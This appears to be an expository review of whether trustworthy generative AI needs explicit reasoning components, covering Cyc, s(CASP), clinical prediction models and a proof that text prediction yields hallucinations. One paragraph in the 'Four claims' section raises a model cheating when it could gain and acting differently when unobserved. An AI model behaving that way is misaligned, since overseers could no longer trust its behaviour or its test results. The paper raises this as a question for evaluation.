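# Does Trustworthy Generative AI Need Explicit Reasoning Components Beyond Learning?

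## The question, the terms and two meanings of trust

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many examples and then produces new text, images or code of the same kind. Doctors, lawyers and programmers now use it for work in which a wrong answer can do damage, and researchers disagree about what would justify relying on it there. Some hold that a learned model has to work together with an explicit reasoning component, such as a logic engine or a program that checks proofs. Others think that learned models already reason well enough alone, or soon will. Most of the dispute concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

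### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters) trained to predict text. It works on tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. During training the network receives the start of a passage that somebody wrote and gives a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes down the sum

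−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trained network produces text in a loop. The network takes the user's prompt and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The system selects one token and adds it to the prompt. The longer text becomes the next input, and the loop repeats until the answer is complete.

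That sum does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who write a certain sentence end it with a popular error and the other 30 end it correctly. A model that gives the error a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61 on the last word. A better-informed model that gives the error only 0.1 has a loss of about 1.64, so training pushes it back towards the error. Predicting text and being correct are therefore different goals, though they overlap a great deal, since much of what people write is true and a model cannot predict a physics textbook well while getting the physics wrong. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe the outputs as plausible but not necessarily correct, and give the case of a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a medical claim. ChatGPT named a real journal and real authors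 who had published in it. Each part of the citation was a likely continuation of the part before, but the article did not exist.

Current models are first trained on prediction. Developers then train them on human ratings or on problems whose answers a program can check, and this checking rewards correctness directly. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to write out a long chain of thought, or series of intermediate steps, before it answers.

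### What an explicit reasoning component does

An explicit reasoning component is a part of a system whose steps follow stated rules, open to human inspection and not learned from data. The simplest kind is an inference engine, a program that derives what follows from a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules in a formal language. Lenat and Marcus offer a small example:

- Rule: for every x, if x is a country, then x has borders.
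- Fact: Andorra is a country.
- Conclusion: Andorra has borders.

The engine matches "Andorra" to x and applies a single pattern of inference, *modus ponens*, which concludes "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". A language model would almost certainly get Andorra right as well. But the engine's conclusion does not depend on how often anyone has written about Andorra's borders, and a reader who doubts it can dispute either the rule or the fact it came from.

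Logicians ask two things of such an engine. It is sound if it never derives anything that does not follow from the premises, and complete if it can derive everything that does. Either property is trivial to get alone: an engine that never outputs anything is sound, and one that outputs every possible sentence is complete. Soundness also promises less than the word suggests. Give the engine the rule that every country has a coast, and it will soundly conclude that landlocked Andorra has one. Completeness, meanwhile, costs time. Lenat and Marcus concede that if the formal language can express whatever English can, the engine runs much too slowly, which is why most symbolic systems settle for a weaker language. (Lenat's own system, Cyc, was a long attempt to escape that choice.)

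Solvers and verifiers matter as much today. A solver searches for an answer that satisfies formally stated constraints, and a verifier decides whether a proposed answer, plan or proof meets a formal standard. Both need a specification, a formal statement of what a correct or safe result must satisfy, and somebody or something has to translate the user's wishes into it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this translation can go wrong. In its example, a network receives three images of handwritten digits and one rule, that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy the rule by labelling every image as a zero.

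Rule-based, or symbolic, AI and neural networks have long been rivals. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) traces both to common origins, including a 1943 paper in which McCulloch and Pitts treated nerve cells as a logical calculus. After the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the field split into two communities with their own conferences and journals. On the symbolic side, Newell and Simon proposed that symbol processing is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action (Sullivan and Elsayed, 2024, *Can Large Language Models Act as Symbolic Reasoners?*). Symbolic systems were commercially successful in the 1980s, and neural networks overtook them in the 2010s. Each side's criticisms of the other have changed little. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) says that symbolic systems are brittle when information is incomplete and that many problems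 are too large for them to compute. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) says that networks often lack the structure that systematic reasoning requires, which echoes a classical argument that they cannot combine concepts systematically. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules in the hope of avoiding both sets of problems.

### Four claims that sound alike

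"Generative AI needs explicit reasoning" can rest on any of four claims, and evidence that settles one may leave the others untouched.

One argument for explicit reasoning components is that learned models cannot reason. Sullivan and Elsayed (2024) found it intuitively unlikely that a system built to predict the next token could reason by itself, though they left the question open. Eight of the 14 studies they reviewed had attached a separate symbolic module to the language model, and the studies did not agree on what "reasoning" meant. A model working without tools would disprove the claim if it solved problems unlike those in its training data by valid steps, even if it failed many others. Some prominent advocates of explicit components no longer make the claim. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), grant that language models show an informal,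 latent kind of reasoning.

Learned models reason, but not reliably enough. The evidence for this claim is an error rate, and "enough" has to be a number set for each task, because a rate that is harmless in drafting letters may be intolerable in setting drug doses. The tests have to resemble real use and include long problems and superficially altered ones. Tran and colleagues complain, for instance, that a model may solve a task one day and fail an analogous task the next because the names have changed. Such findings go out of date quickly. In the same chapter, they also criticize OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, for poor multiplication, but that is weak evidence about later models until somebody repeats the test on them.

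One claim against learned models is that even if they are reliable, nobody can check. High scores do not refute this. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two kinds of opacity: experts may be unable to explain how the training data produced a network's parameters, and they may be unable to explain why a given input leads to a given output. The claim depends on whether people can either trace an answer to what actually produced it or check the answer without knowing its origin. Checking is often much easier than tracing. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author found it.

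Learned models reason well, but their aims may be bad, and a capable system with bad aims does more harm than an incapable one. Accuracy tests are nearly irrelevant to this problem. The useful evidence is how a model behaves when it could gain by cheating, and whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. An explicit component helps only if someone has foreseen the harm and written a rule against it. A proof checker, for example, accepts any valid proof, regardless of who wrote it or why.

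### A record of success, or grounds to inspect

"Trustworthy" is also ambiguous. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines it relative to a "contract", the particular thing a user counts on the system to do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is the user's attitude and may have no basis in that capability, as when people trust a system because its interface is polished. When trust does have such a basis, the paper distinguishes two sources, using a doctor as its example. Patients may trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her conclusions, which the paper calls intrinsic trust, or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses, which it calls extrinsic trust. More plainly, the two sources are inspectable grounds and a measured record.

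A clinic can decide whether to use AI in breast screening from its record, without any account of what the network detects in an image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

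The case for grounds comes from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia. (Neither system generates text, but the distinction also applies to systems that do.) Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. A score of 1 means that the model always ranks patients who died above those who survived, and 0.5 is chance. A less accurate program that learned readable rules had found that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked. A model that used the pattern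 to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what other problems of this kind the networks contained.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, explain the episode differently. The model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to survive *with* usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen *without* it. On this view, changing the weight on asthma by hand corrected only one effect of a mismatch that affects the whole model. That seems right, and it makes the episode a warning about records as much as an argument for readable rules, because the model earned its high score on a different contract from the one its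 users needed. A good record may also not hold at a new site. Lasko and colleagues note that a clinical model trained on data from two hospitals can do well at both and be close to random at a third. For mammography, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, reports a pooled score of about 0.89 on the same scale for AI reading alone, with a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.

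Grounds that people can inspect may still be bad grounds. *From understanding to justifying* discusses a system whose makers claimed it could recognise criminals from photographs of faces. They could explain which facial distances drove each verdict, but there was still no good reason to believe the verdicts, because no scientific theory connects faces with crime. The paper defends computational reliabilism, the philosophical position that several kinds of grounds can justify belief in a system's output, and that strong grounds can make up for a missing kind, even when what is missing is an explanation.

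Learning alone can sometimes produce a system whose grounds people can inspect. The asthma rule was readable, and a program had learned it from data. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 pneumonia patients, with a separate graph for the effect of each factor. It scored 0.857 on another 4,352 patients, slightly above the 0.846 scored by random forests, a standard method whose models are hard to read. So the need for people to inspect a system does not by itself show that the system needs a logic engine.

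### Where learning stops

Several parts of present systems don't fit neatly into either learning or explicit reasoning. For example, a language model may multiply two long numbers by calling a calculator. The calculator uses rules that did not come from training, which gives a reason to trust the product but not the rest of the answer. The network still determines whether to call the calculator, what to enter and what to do with the result, and Chiatti and colleagues describe the choice of tools and the use of their results as often brittle.

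A checker used only in training is harder to classify. For example, a proof checker might mark a model's attempts during training, and the developers might then release the model without it. Marra and colleagues count such supervision among the ways symbolic methods already serve the leading models. Their distinction between encouraging compliance with a rule and enforcing it settles the matter for this report. Rewards and penalties in training encourage compliance, but they allow trade-offs and guarantee nothing about the next input. Enforcement needs a part that can check, restrict, repair or reject an output while the system is running.

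A written chain of thought looks the most like reasoning but is the weakest candidate for an explicit component. The model generates the steps token by token, the same way it generates the answer, and no rule prevents a bad step. If a separate program checks the steps, that program is the explicit component.

The working definition is therefore that a system goes beyond learning when one of its parts follows stated, inspectable, unlearned rules while the system is in use, and either produces some of the result or can reject it. The calculator qualifies, but the training-time checker and the chain of thought do not. The part can itself be a neural network. Tran and colleagues describe a network built by translating logical formulas into its connections, with a proof that its lowest-energy states are exactly the assignments of true and false that satisfy the formulas. This network qualifies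 because the rules it carries out are stated and unlearned.

Some researchers define neurosymbolic AI much more broadly. For Chiatti and colleagues, the symbolic component can be any computer program, and their examples include game-playing systems that follow the rules of Go and the ordinary code that companies wrap around their models. Whether coding agents (language models that write and run software) count as neurosymbolic is disputed, and the answer depends on which definition is used. Under the broad definition, nearly every deployed system already has explicit components, so the claim that trustworthy AI needs them is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to build. Even the narrower definition includes a pocket calculator, so the label alone settles little. The important questions in each case are which part of the result can be trusted because of the explicit component and how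 much still depends on the learned model's track record.

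## Cyc: hand-written knowledge with an inference engine

Cyc is the best-known attempt to give a computer common sense by writing it down. Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began work on it in 1984. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) describes the original plan, a ten-year project to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. Lenat (1995) argues that a program can't understand text without knowing a good deal about the world, and can't learn that knowledge from text it doesn't understand. He hoped to solve this problem by having people write roughly a million axioms by hand. Cyc would then collect further knowledge through language and machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s.

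Nearly 30 years after that target date, Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely learned AI, used Cyc to argue that a trustworthy general AI will have to combine a language model with a formal reasoner. They hold that a general AI needs sixteen capabilities before people can trust it where errors have serious consequences. Language models do poorly at most of them. Cyc has some engineering solution for each, but its knowledge is often too sparse, its English too clumsy and its answers too slow.

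Lenat and Marcus propose the sixteen capabilities for general AI. In a footnote, they exempt calculators and calendar apps, which have almost none of the capabilities, because people understand what to trust these tools with. By the same reasoning, a language model confined to one task with a well-measured error rate might not need them either.

### Sixteen requirements

Whether the conclusion follows depends on which of the sixteen requirements concern behaviour and which concern internal structure. Any system could meet a requirement about behaviour, however it is built, but a requirement that people can inspect some structure inside the system is much harder for a learned model to meet.

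| Group | Requirements | What would meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Deduction; induction from cases; analogy; abduction (inference to the best explanation) | Behaviour |
| Meaning | Quantifiers ("every", "some"); modals ("hopes that", "believes that"); contexts | Behaviour |
| Changing or conflicting evidence | Revising beliefs that hold only by default; weighing arguments for and against | Behaviour |
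| Fitness for the task | A sense of what the user knows; speed; language and, where the task needs it, a body; broad knowledge | Behaviour |
| Accountability | Explanation; knowledge of its own knowledge; explicit ethics | Behaviour and inspectable structure |

"Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not all share one mother. Logic expresses this difference through the order of the quantifiers. The first sentence becomes "there is an x such that for every Swede y, x is y's king", and the second becomes "for every Swede y there is an x such that x is y's mother". A tester can check whether a system handles this distinction by asking whether two Swedes must have the same mother. A system that answers many such questions correctly meets the requirement, whether or not it contains quantifiers.

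Explanation depends partly on how a system stores its knowledge. Lenat and Marcus want a user to be able to keep asking "why?" until the answers reach first principles or given facts, with a recorded source for each piece of knowledge along the way. A language model can produce the series of answers, although they may not match what went on inside it. But it spreads what it has learned over billions of parameters and keeps no record of where each belief came from. Part of self-knowledge also requires such a record, since the system should have access to the history of every fact it uses. Explicit ethics includes behaviour, such as keeping a promise, but Lenat and Marcus also want everyone the system affects to be able to read its current ethical rules. They admit that their standard of explanation is higher than the one people usually apply to each other, though they think science and important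 medical or financial decisions call for it.

So thirteen of the sixteen requirements are reasons to use a formal reasoner only as long as learned models fail to meet them. Much of the 2023 paper's evidence that they fail comes from single exchanges with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe and whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they weren't round. These exchanges illustrate well how brittle a 2023 chatbot was, but they don't give an error rate and are very weak evidence about the models of 2026. The case for the other three requirements is partly structural, so that part doesn't go out of date as models improve.

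### A daughter's first step

The paper illustrates how a formal reasoner handles common sense with the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

Somebody first has to put the situation into logic. Let *p* be the person, *d* the daughter and *e* the event. The main part of the description is

daughter(p, d) ∧ sees(p, e) ∧ action(e, Walking) ∧ performer(e, d),

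where ∧ means "and". A further clause rules out any earlier event in which *d* walked. The engine also needs some general rules:

- A1: People love their children.
- A2: Learning that someone you love has achieved something significant makes you happy.
- A3: People smile when something makes them happy.
- A4: A person's first step is a significant achievement.
- A5: Anyone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
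- A6: A daughter is one of a person's children.

Each has a formal version. For example, A1 becomes ∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), which means "for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y".

The engine now assumes the opposite of what it hopes to show, namely that *p* is not smiling during *e*, and looks for a contradiction. This gives it a definite target, so it can tell when it has finished. Lenat and Marcus give the opening steps and leave the rest to the reader, but the whole chain goes roughly like this:

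1. From A6 and A1, people love their daughters.
2. *d* is *p*'s daughter, so *p* loves *d*.
3. *p* sees *e*, so by A5 *p* knows that *d* is walking.
4. *d* has never walked before, so by A4 this is a significant achievement.
5. By A2, *p* is happy.
6. By A3, *p* is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

The engine takes the situation and the rules as given, so it must reject the assumption. The chain of steps is also the explanation for its conclusion.

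Every step is valid, but the rules are true only by default, so the engine has produced a strong argument rather than a proof that this parent is smiling. Parents sometimes cry at such moments, and a few do not love their children. Longer arguments are also weaker. If each of six rules held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold together about 74% of the time. With a hundred rules that each held in 99% of cases, the figure would be 37%, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. The conclusion may still be true when one of the rules fails. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the danger and suggest using a language model to check whether people have written about anything like a given deduction, which deserves suspicion if they hardly ever have.

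### Writing down what people leave out

Cyc needed six rules to answer one question about one parent, and tens of millions to cover common sense in general. Most of these rules are too obvious for anyone to have put in print, so Lenat's staff looked for them in what ordinary text leaves unsaid. In the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. From this pair, the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalized each statement as far as they could. For example, "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts".

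Good generalisations saved Cyc's staff a lot of work. Writing separate rules to say that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would have taken on the order of a hundred million rules. Instead, the staff connected Cyc to the Linnaean classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

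Even so, the work took about 2,000 person-years over four decades. Adding people didn't help much, because larger teams generally got less done in total. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), an overview by Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, reports more than 25 million rules and assertions about 1.5 million concepts. It puts the cost at a quarter of a billion dollars, or roughly ten dollars per assertion. Cycorp defends the expense on the grounds that the knowledge is reusable. It has applied one rule, that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream, to oil pipelines, blood vessels, road traffic and drinking straws. An application in network security needed only one new assertion for every 10,000 that Cyc already had.

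### Speed without a general prover

Most symbolic systems stay fast by using simpler languages, which greatly limits what they can express. A typical knowledge graph stores only three-part statements, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and has great trouble representing what one country believes a second wants a third to expect. Lenat's team wanted Cyc to express such sentences, so its language, CycL, is a higher-order logic, in which statements can be about other statements, including what somebody believes or what the inference engine is currently trying to do.

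This expressiveness makes inference slower. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem and expected to solve it with heuristics, strategies for guessing how to jump ahead. The eventual design separates Cyc's knowledge from its inference methods. People write each assertion in CycL, and Cyc stores additional versions in formats suited to its specialised reasoners, which grew in number from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023.

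One specialised reasoner handles chains of location. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to link dozens of statements that one place lies inside another. The specialised reasoner computes all such chains in advance and looks the answer up in one step. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. On each problem, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress runs first. All the reasoners are then tried on what is left, and the cycle repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of its allotted time. If Cyc proves too slow for a new application, the team shows Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts and asks how they avoid so many steps. The team often turns their answer into a new reasoner.

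Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. The team eventually noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over a period of decades. They switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc is not complete, so its failure to find an argument doesn't mean that there is none. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no engine could be complete for full higher-order logic, but Cyc also misses proofs that a prover with unlimited time would find. Its soundness depends on more than 1,100 separate programs, and a bug in any of them could produce a step that doesn't follow.

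Contexts also save time by letting assertions share assumptions. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, and assertions in the one for 2023 don't each have to begin "In the year 2023". Contexts also protect Cyc from contradictions. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a single one could ruin a knowledge base of any size. Cycorp therefore requires consistency only within each context, much as people treat the ground as flat in daily life while knowing that the earth is round. For example, Cyc can list several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and none in the real world.

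Since most rules have exceptions, Cyc often finds arguments on both sides of a question. Suppose most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc constructs an argument for each language and prefers the one for Basque because it uses the more specific rule. Preferring the more specific rule is also only a rule of thumb, but a user who disagrees with the choice can see both arguments and why Cyc preferred one.

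### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus propose five ways of combining a system like Cyc with a language model:

- Cyc checks what the model produces and rejects false statements.
- Cyc generates millions or billions of commonsense statements as training data, and perhaps removes falsehoods from the rest of the training text.
- The model translates English into candidate CycL assertions, which Cyc corrects and adds to its knowledge base.
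- Cyc derives new consequences from what a user and the model have said, and feeds them back into the conversation.
- Cyc supplies the explicit reasons and sources that the model lacks.

Training a model on Cyc's statements would only encourage it to agree with them. Using Cyc to reject answers while the system is running would support trust much more, because it would constrain what the system can output, though only on subjects that Cyc covers.

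The idea of supplying reasons has the best support, which comes from a project by Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical methods had linked small mutations in patients' DNA to their diseases, but the correlations were very noisy. Cyc treated each correlation as a hypothesis and searched for a causal chain that could explain it, for example from a mutation through a nearby gene, a protein and a chemical reaction to bone loss and early osteoporosis. Such chains usually made predictions along the way, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which researchers could then test against the patient records. However, the learned part was a set of correlations, not a language model.

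Most of the proposals for combining Cyc with a language model need something that reliably translates English into CycL. Lenat and Marcus tried GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on a question asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed the Cyc team at first glance, but the formula had the date touching the object, contained nothing that stood for "you", and used several predicates wrongly. Lenat and Marcus hoped it might be close enough for Cyc to repair by checking whether it could already prove or disprove the statement. But such mistakes undermine the main reason for having a formal reasoner, since the engine will reason correctly from a formula that means something else. GPT-3's errors don't show how current models would perform, and using language models to translate problems for solvers has since become its own research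 field.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the whole strategy on historical grounds. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. General methods improve as computation gets cheaper, but the supply of people who can write axioms does not grow with it. Built-in knowledge appeals to researchers who assume that their computers will stay as they are. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent things like space, objects and multiple agents, and should build in only methods that can discover this complexity.

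Sutton's lesson has held up very well as a prediction about common sense. Language models acquired a breadth and fluency that Lenat and Marcus themselves say Cyc lacks, without anyone having to enter facts such as "barns have roofs" by hand. The lesson is less damaging to inference engines than to hand-written knowledge, because Sutton counts search as well as learning among the methods that scale, and much of what a solver does is search. Cyc's history also fits the lesson poorly, because hand-built shortcuts beat its general method, the theorem prover, for decades while computers became thousands of times faster. The lesson is about performance, so it doesn't settle whether anyone can check the answers of a system that performs well.

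Davis raises a more practical objection, that outsiders can hardly tell how well Cyc works. He shares the goal of giving AI common sense and wrote a book with Marcus on the need for it. He presumes that nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true, because people wrote them by hand. Their coverage of common sense matters more, but nobody has a representative sample of common sense to measure it with. By 2016 the last extensive description of Cyc was 26 years old. Cycorp had published very few examples of its reasoning, and most of those involved little more than sorting things into categories. Davis reports that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure and that few outside the project used it, even when they needed a source of everyday knowledge.

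He asked for outside tests that would diagnose failures as well as count them. For a given inference, testers would check whether Cyc had the necessary knowledge. If it did but still failed, they would find out whether its methods were too weak, took too long or ranked a wrong answer above the right one. If it lacked the knowledge, they would estimate the work needed to add it without making other answers worse. He also wanted variants of each published example, to show that irrelevant rules don't lead Cyc astray, which is a serious worry when it has 25 million rules. Without such tests, Cyc is an odd model of trustworthy AI, because the public has no record of how often its answers are right, even though customers can inspect the grounds for any single answer.

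Liu is harsher in *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025. Liu estimates that the project produced 30 million rules and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, finds no evidence of general intelligence, and partly blames the company's secrecy. In a summary quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Liu recalls Lenat's prediction that Cyc, once it had enough knowledge, would learn by reading and run its own scientific experiments, and says this breakthrough never came. The 2023 paper supports this account. By then, software had made it faster to add knowledge, but a person still checked every axiom.

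Cyc's defenders point to its customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for banks that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and the system had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Davis grants that customers who have paid for 30 years must be reasonably satisfied, but finds this hard to interpret without knowing what they use Cyc for. They may value careful custom software more than common sense. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, argues that techniques rooted in Cyc for representing context, organising hierarchies and reasoning at scale now affect most people's lives.

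In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus concedes the most about Cyc. He does not expect anyone to use it as a ready-made replacement for language models. He writes that Lenat "didn't fully succeed" and that the field will need a different path, but that it still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. This position keeps the sixteen requirements as a goal without relying on Cyc itself to meet them.

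### A smaller reasoner and two more requirements

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, propose one such path. They want to replace Cyc's 1,100 reasoners, which are proprietary, with a single open-source system called s(CASP). It uses answer set programming, a style of logic programming designed for rules with exceptions. Two of its rules might be

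flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- penguin(X).

The sign ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program cannot prove what follows. So X flies if X is a bird and the program cannot prove that X is abnormal. Penguins are abnormal, so the rule does not apply to them.

Many answer set programs begin by replacing the variables in their rules with every individual in the knowledge base. With 10,000 individuals, a rule with three variables can turn into a trillion rules. s(CASP) avoids this because it is goal-directed, meaning it works backwards from the question and uses only the rules it needs. Asked whether Tweety flies, it finds a rule that concludes "flies", confirms that Tweety is a bird, and then tries to show that Tweety is abnormal. This fails because nothing makes Tweety a penguin, so it concludes that Tweety flies. The steps it took serve as an explanation of the answer. Related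 programs can learn such rules and their exceptions from data, which avoids some of the handwork that made Cyc so expensive.

Tudor and colleagues add two requirements to the sixteen. A system should detect inconsistencies, such as a person who sits and stands at the same time, and it should be able to keep several possible worlds apart. Their example for the second is Nemo, a fish who can talk in the cartoon world but not in the real one. Cyc's contexts already do something similar. The new work goes further than Lenat and Marcus by connecting the reasoner to language models. In a restaurant chatbot, for example, the language model turns what the user says into formal statements about budget and taste, and s(CASP) works out what the chatbot still has to ask and which restaurant to recommend.

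The paper scores three approaches against all eighteen requirements. It gives s(CASP) full marks on seventeen and partial marks on analogy, while Cyc gets full marks on seven and deep learning on four. These scores deserve little weight. They are the researchers' own judgements, not results on a common test. s(CASP) gets credit for fluent language that a language model supplies, while deep learning is scored without the help of a reasoner. The requirement called "quantifier-fluency" has also changed meaning and now covers the ability to cope with missing information. And s(CASP) gets full marks for broad and deep knowledge, although the paper's conclusion says it still needs a large foundation of common sense like Cyc's.

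A more convincing result comes from a Finnish company, Forsante, which has used s(CASP) in a commercial guide to treatment with the antipsychotic drug clozapine. The product is certified under the European Union's medical device regulations, though a guide to one drug needs far fewer rules than common sense does.

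## Why models trained to predict text state falsehoods

Cyc fails to answer some questions because nobody has entered the relevant fact. A language model that lacks a fact often makes up an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

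A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Some hallucinations repeat popular errors in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that training a model to predict text would produce hallucinations even if every training sentence were true.

### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

To generate only valid text, a model must give almost no probability to invalid text, so its probabilities could also be used to tell the two apart. A model whose probabilities do this poorly must also generate invalid text.

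To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. Training text has the distribution p, which gives errors no probability at all. The trained model gives each text x a probability q(x). Now set a classification test in which half of the examples come from p and the other half are errors picked at random. The model's probabilities act as the classifier, which accepts x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

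err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_class is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the classifier accepts, and add up their probabilities under the model and again under p. The difference between the two totals is δ.

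The proof has two cases, one for each kind of classifier mistake. In the first, the classifier accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_class. In the second, the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share m of the training distribution, and so m/2 of the test. The model's total probability for everything the classifier rejects must be within δ of m. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

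For example, suppose the only texts are statements of 1,000 people's birthdays, and the model has learned the names but nothing about the dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model spreads its probability evenly, so each statement gets 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold, and the classifier rejects everything. It is wrong on the valid half of the test, so err_class is 0.5, and δ is zero because the classifier accepts nothing. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

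A model can avoid errors altogether by replying "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating its training text word for word. Such a model has a large δ, because it is a poor match for the distribution of text it is supposed to predict. Training on prediction pushes δ towards zero, because if the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the loss. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a model straight after this stage. Later training can raise δ again, and OpenAI's measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

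A classifier can also fail because the model is poorly suited to the task. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D. Longer reasoning can fix this kind of error without an explicit reasoning component, but it can't recover a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday.

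### Facts that appear only once

The number of such birthdays depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training set. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds a naturalist has recorded belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Similarly, the facts that appear once in the training set are a guide to those that don't appear at all.

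Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that would let anyone work out one from another. With N training examples and a singleton rate of sr, they show that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364.

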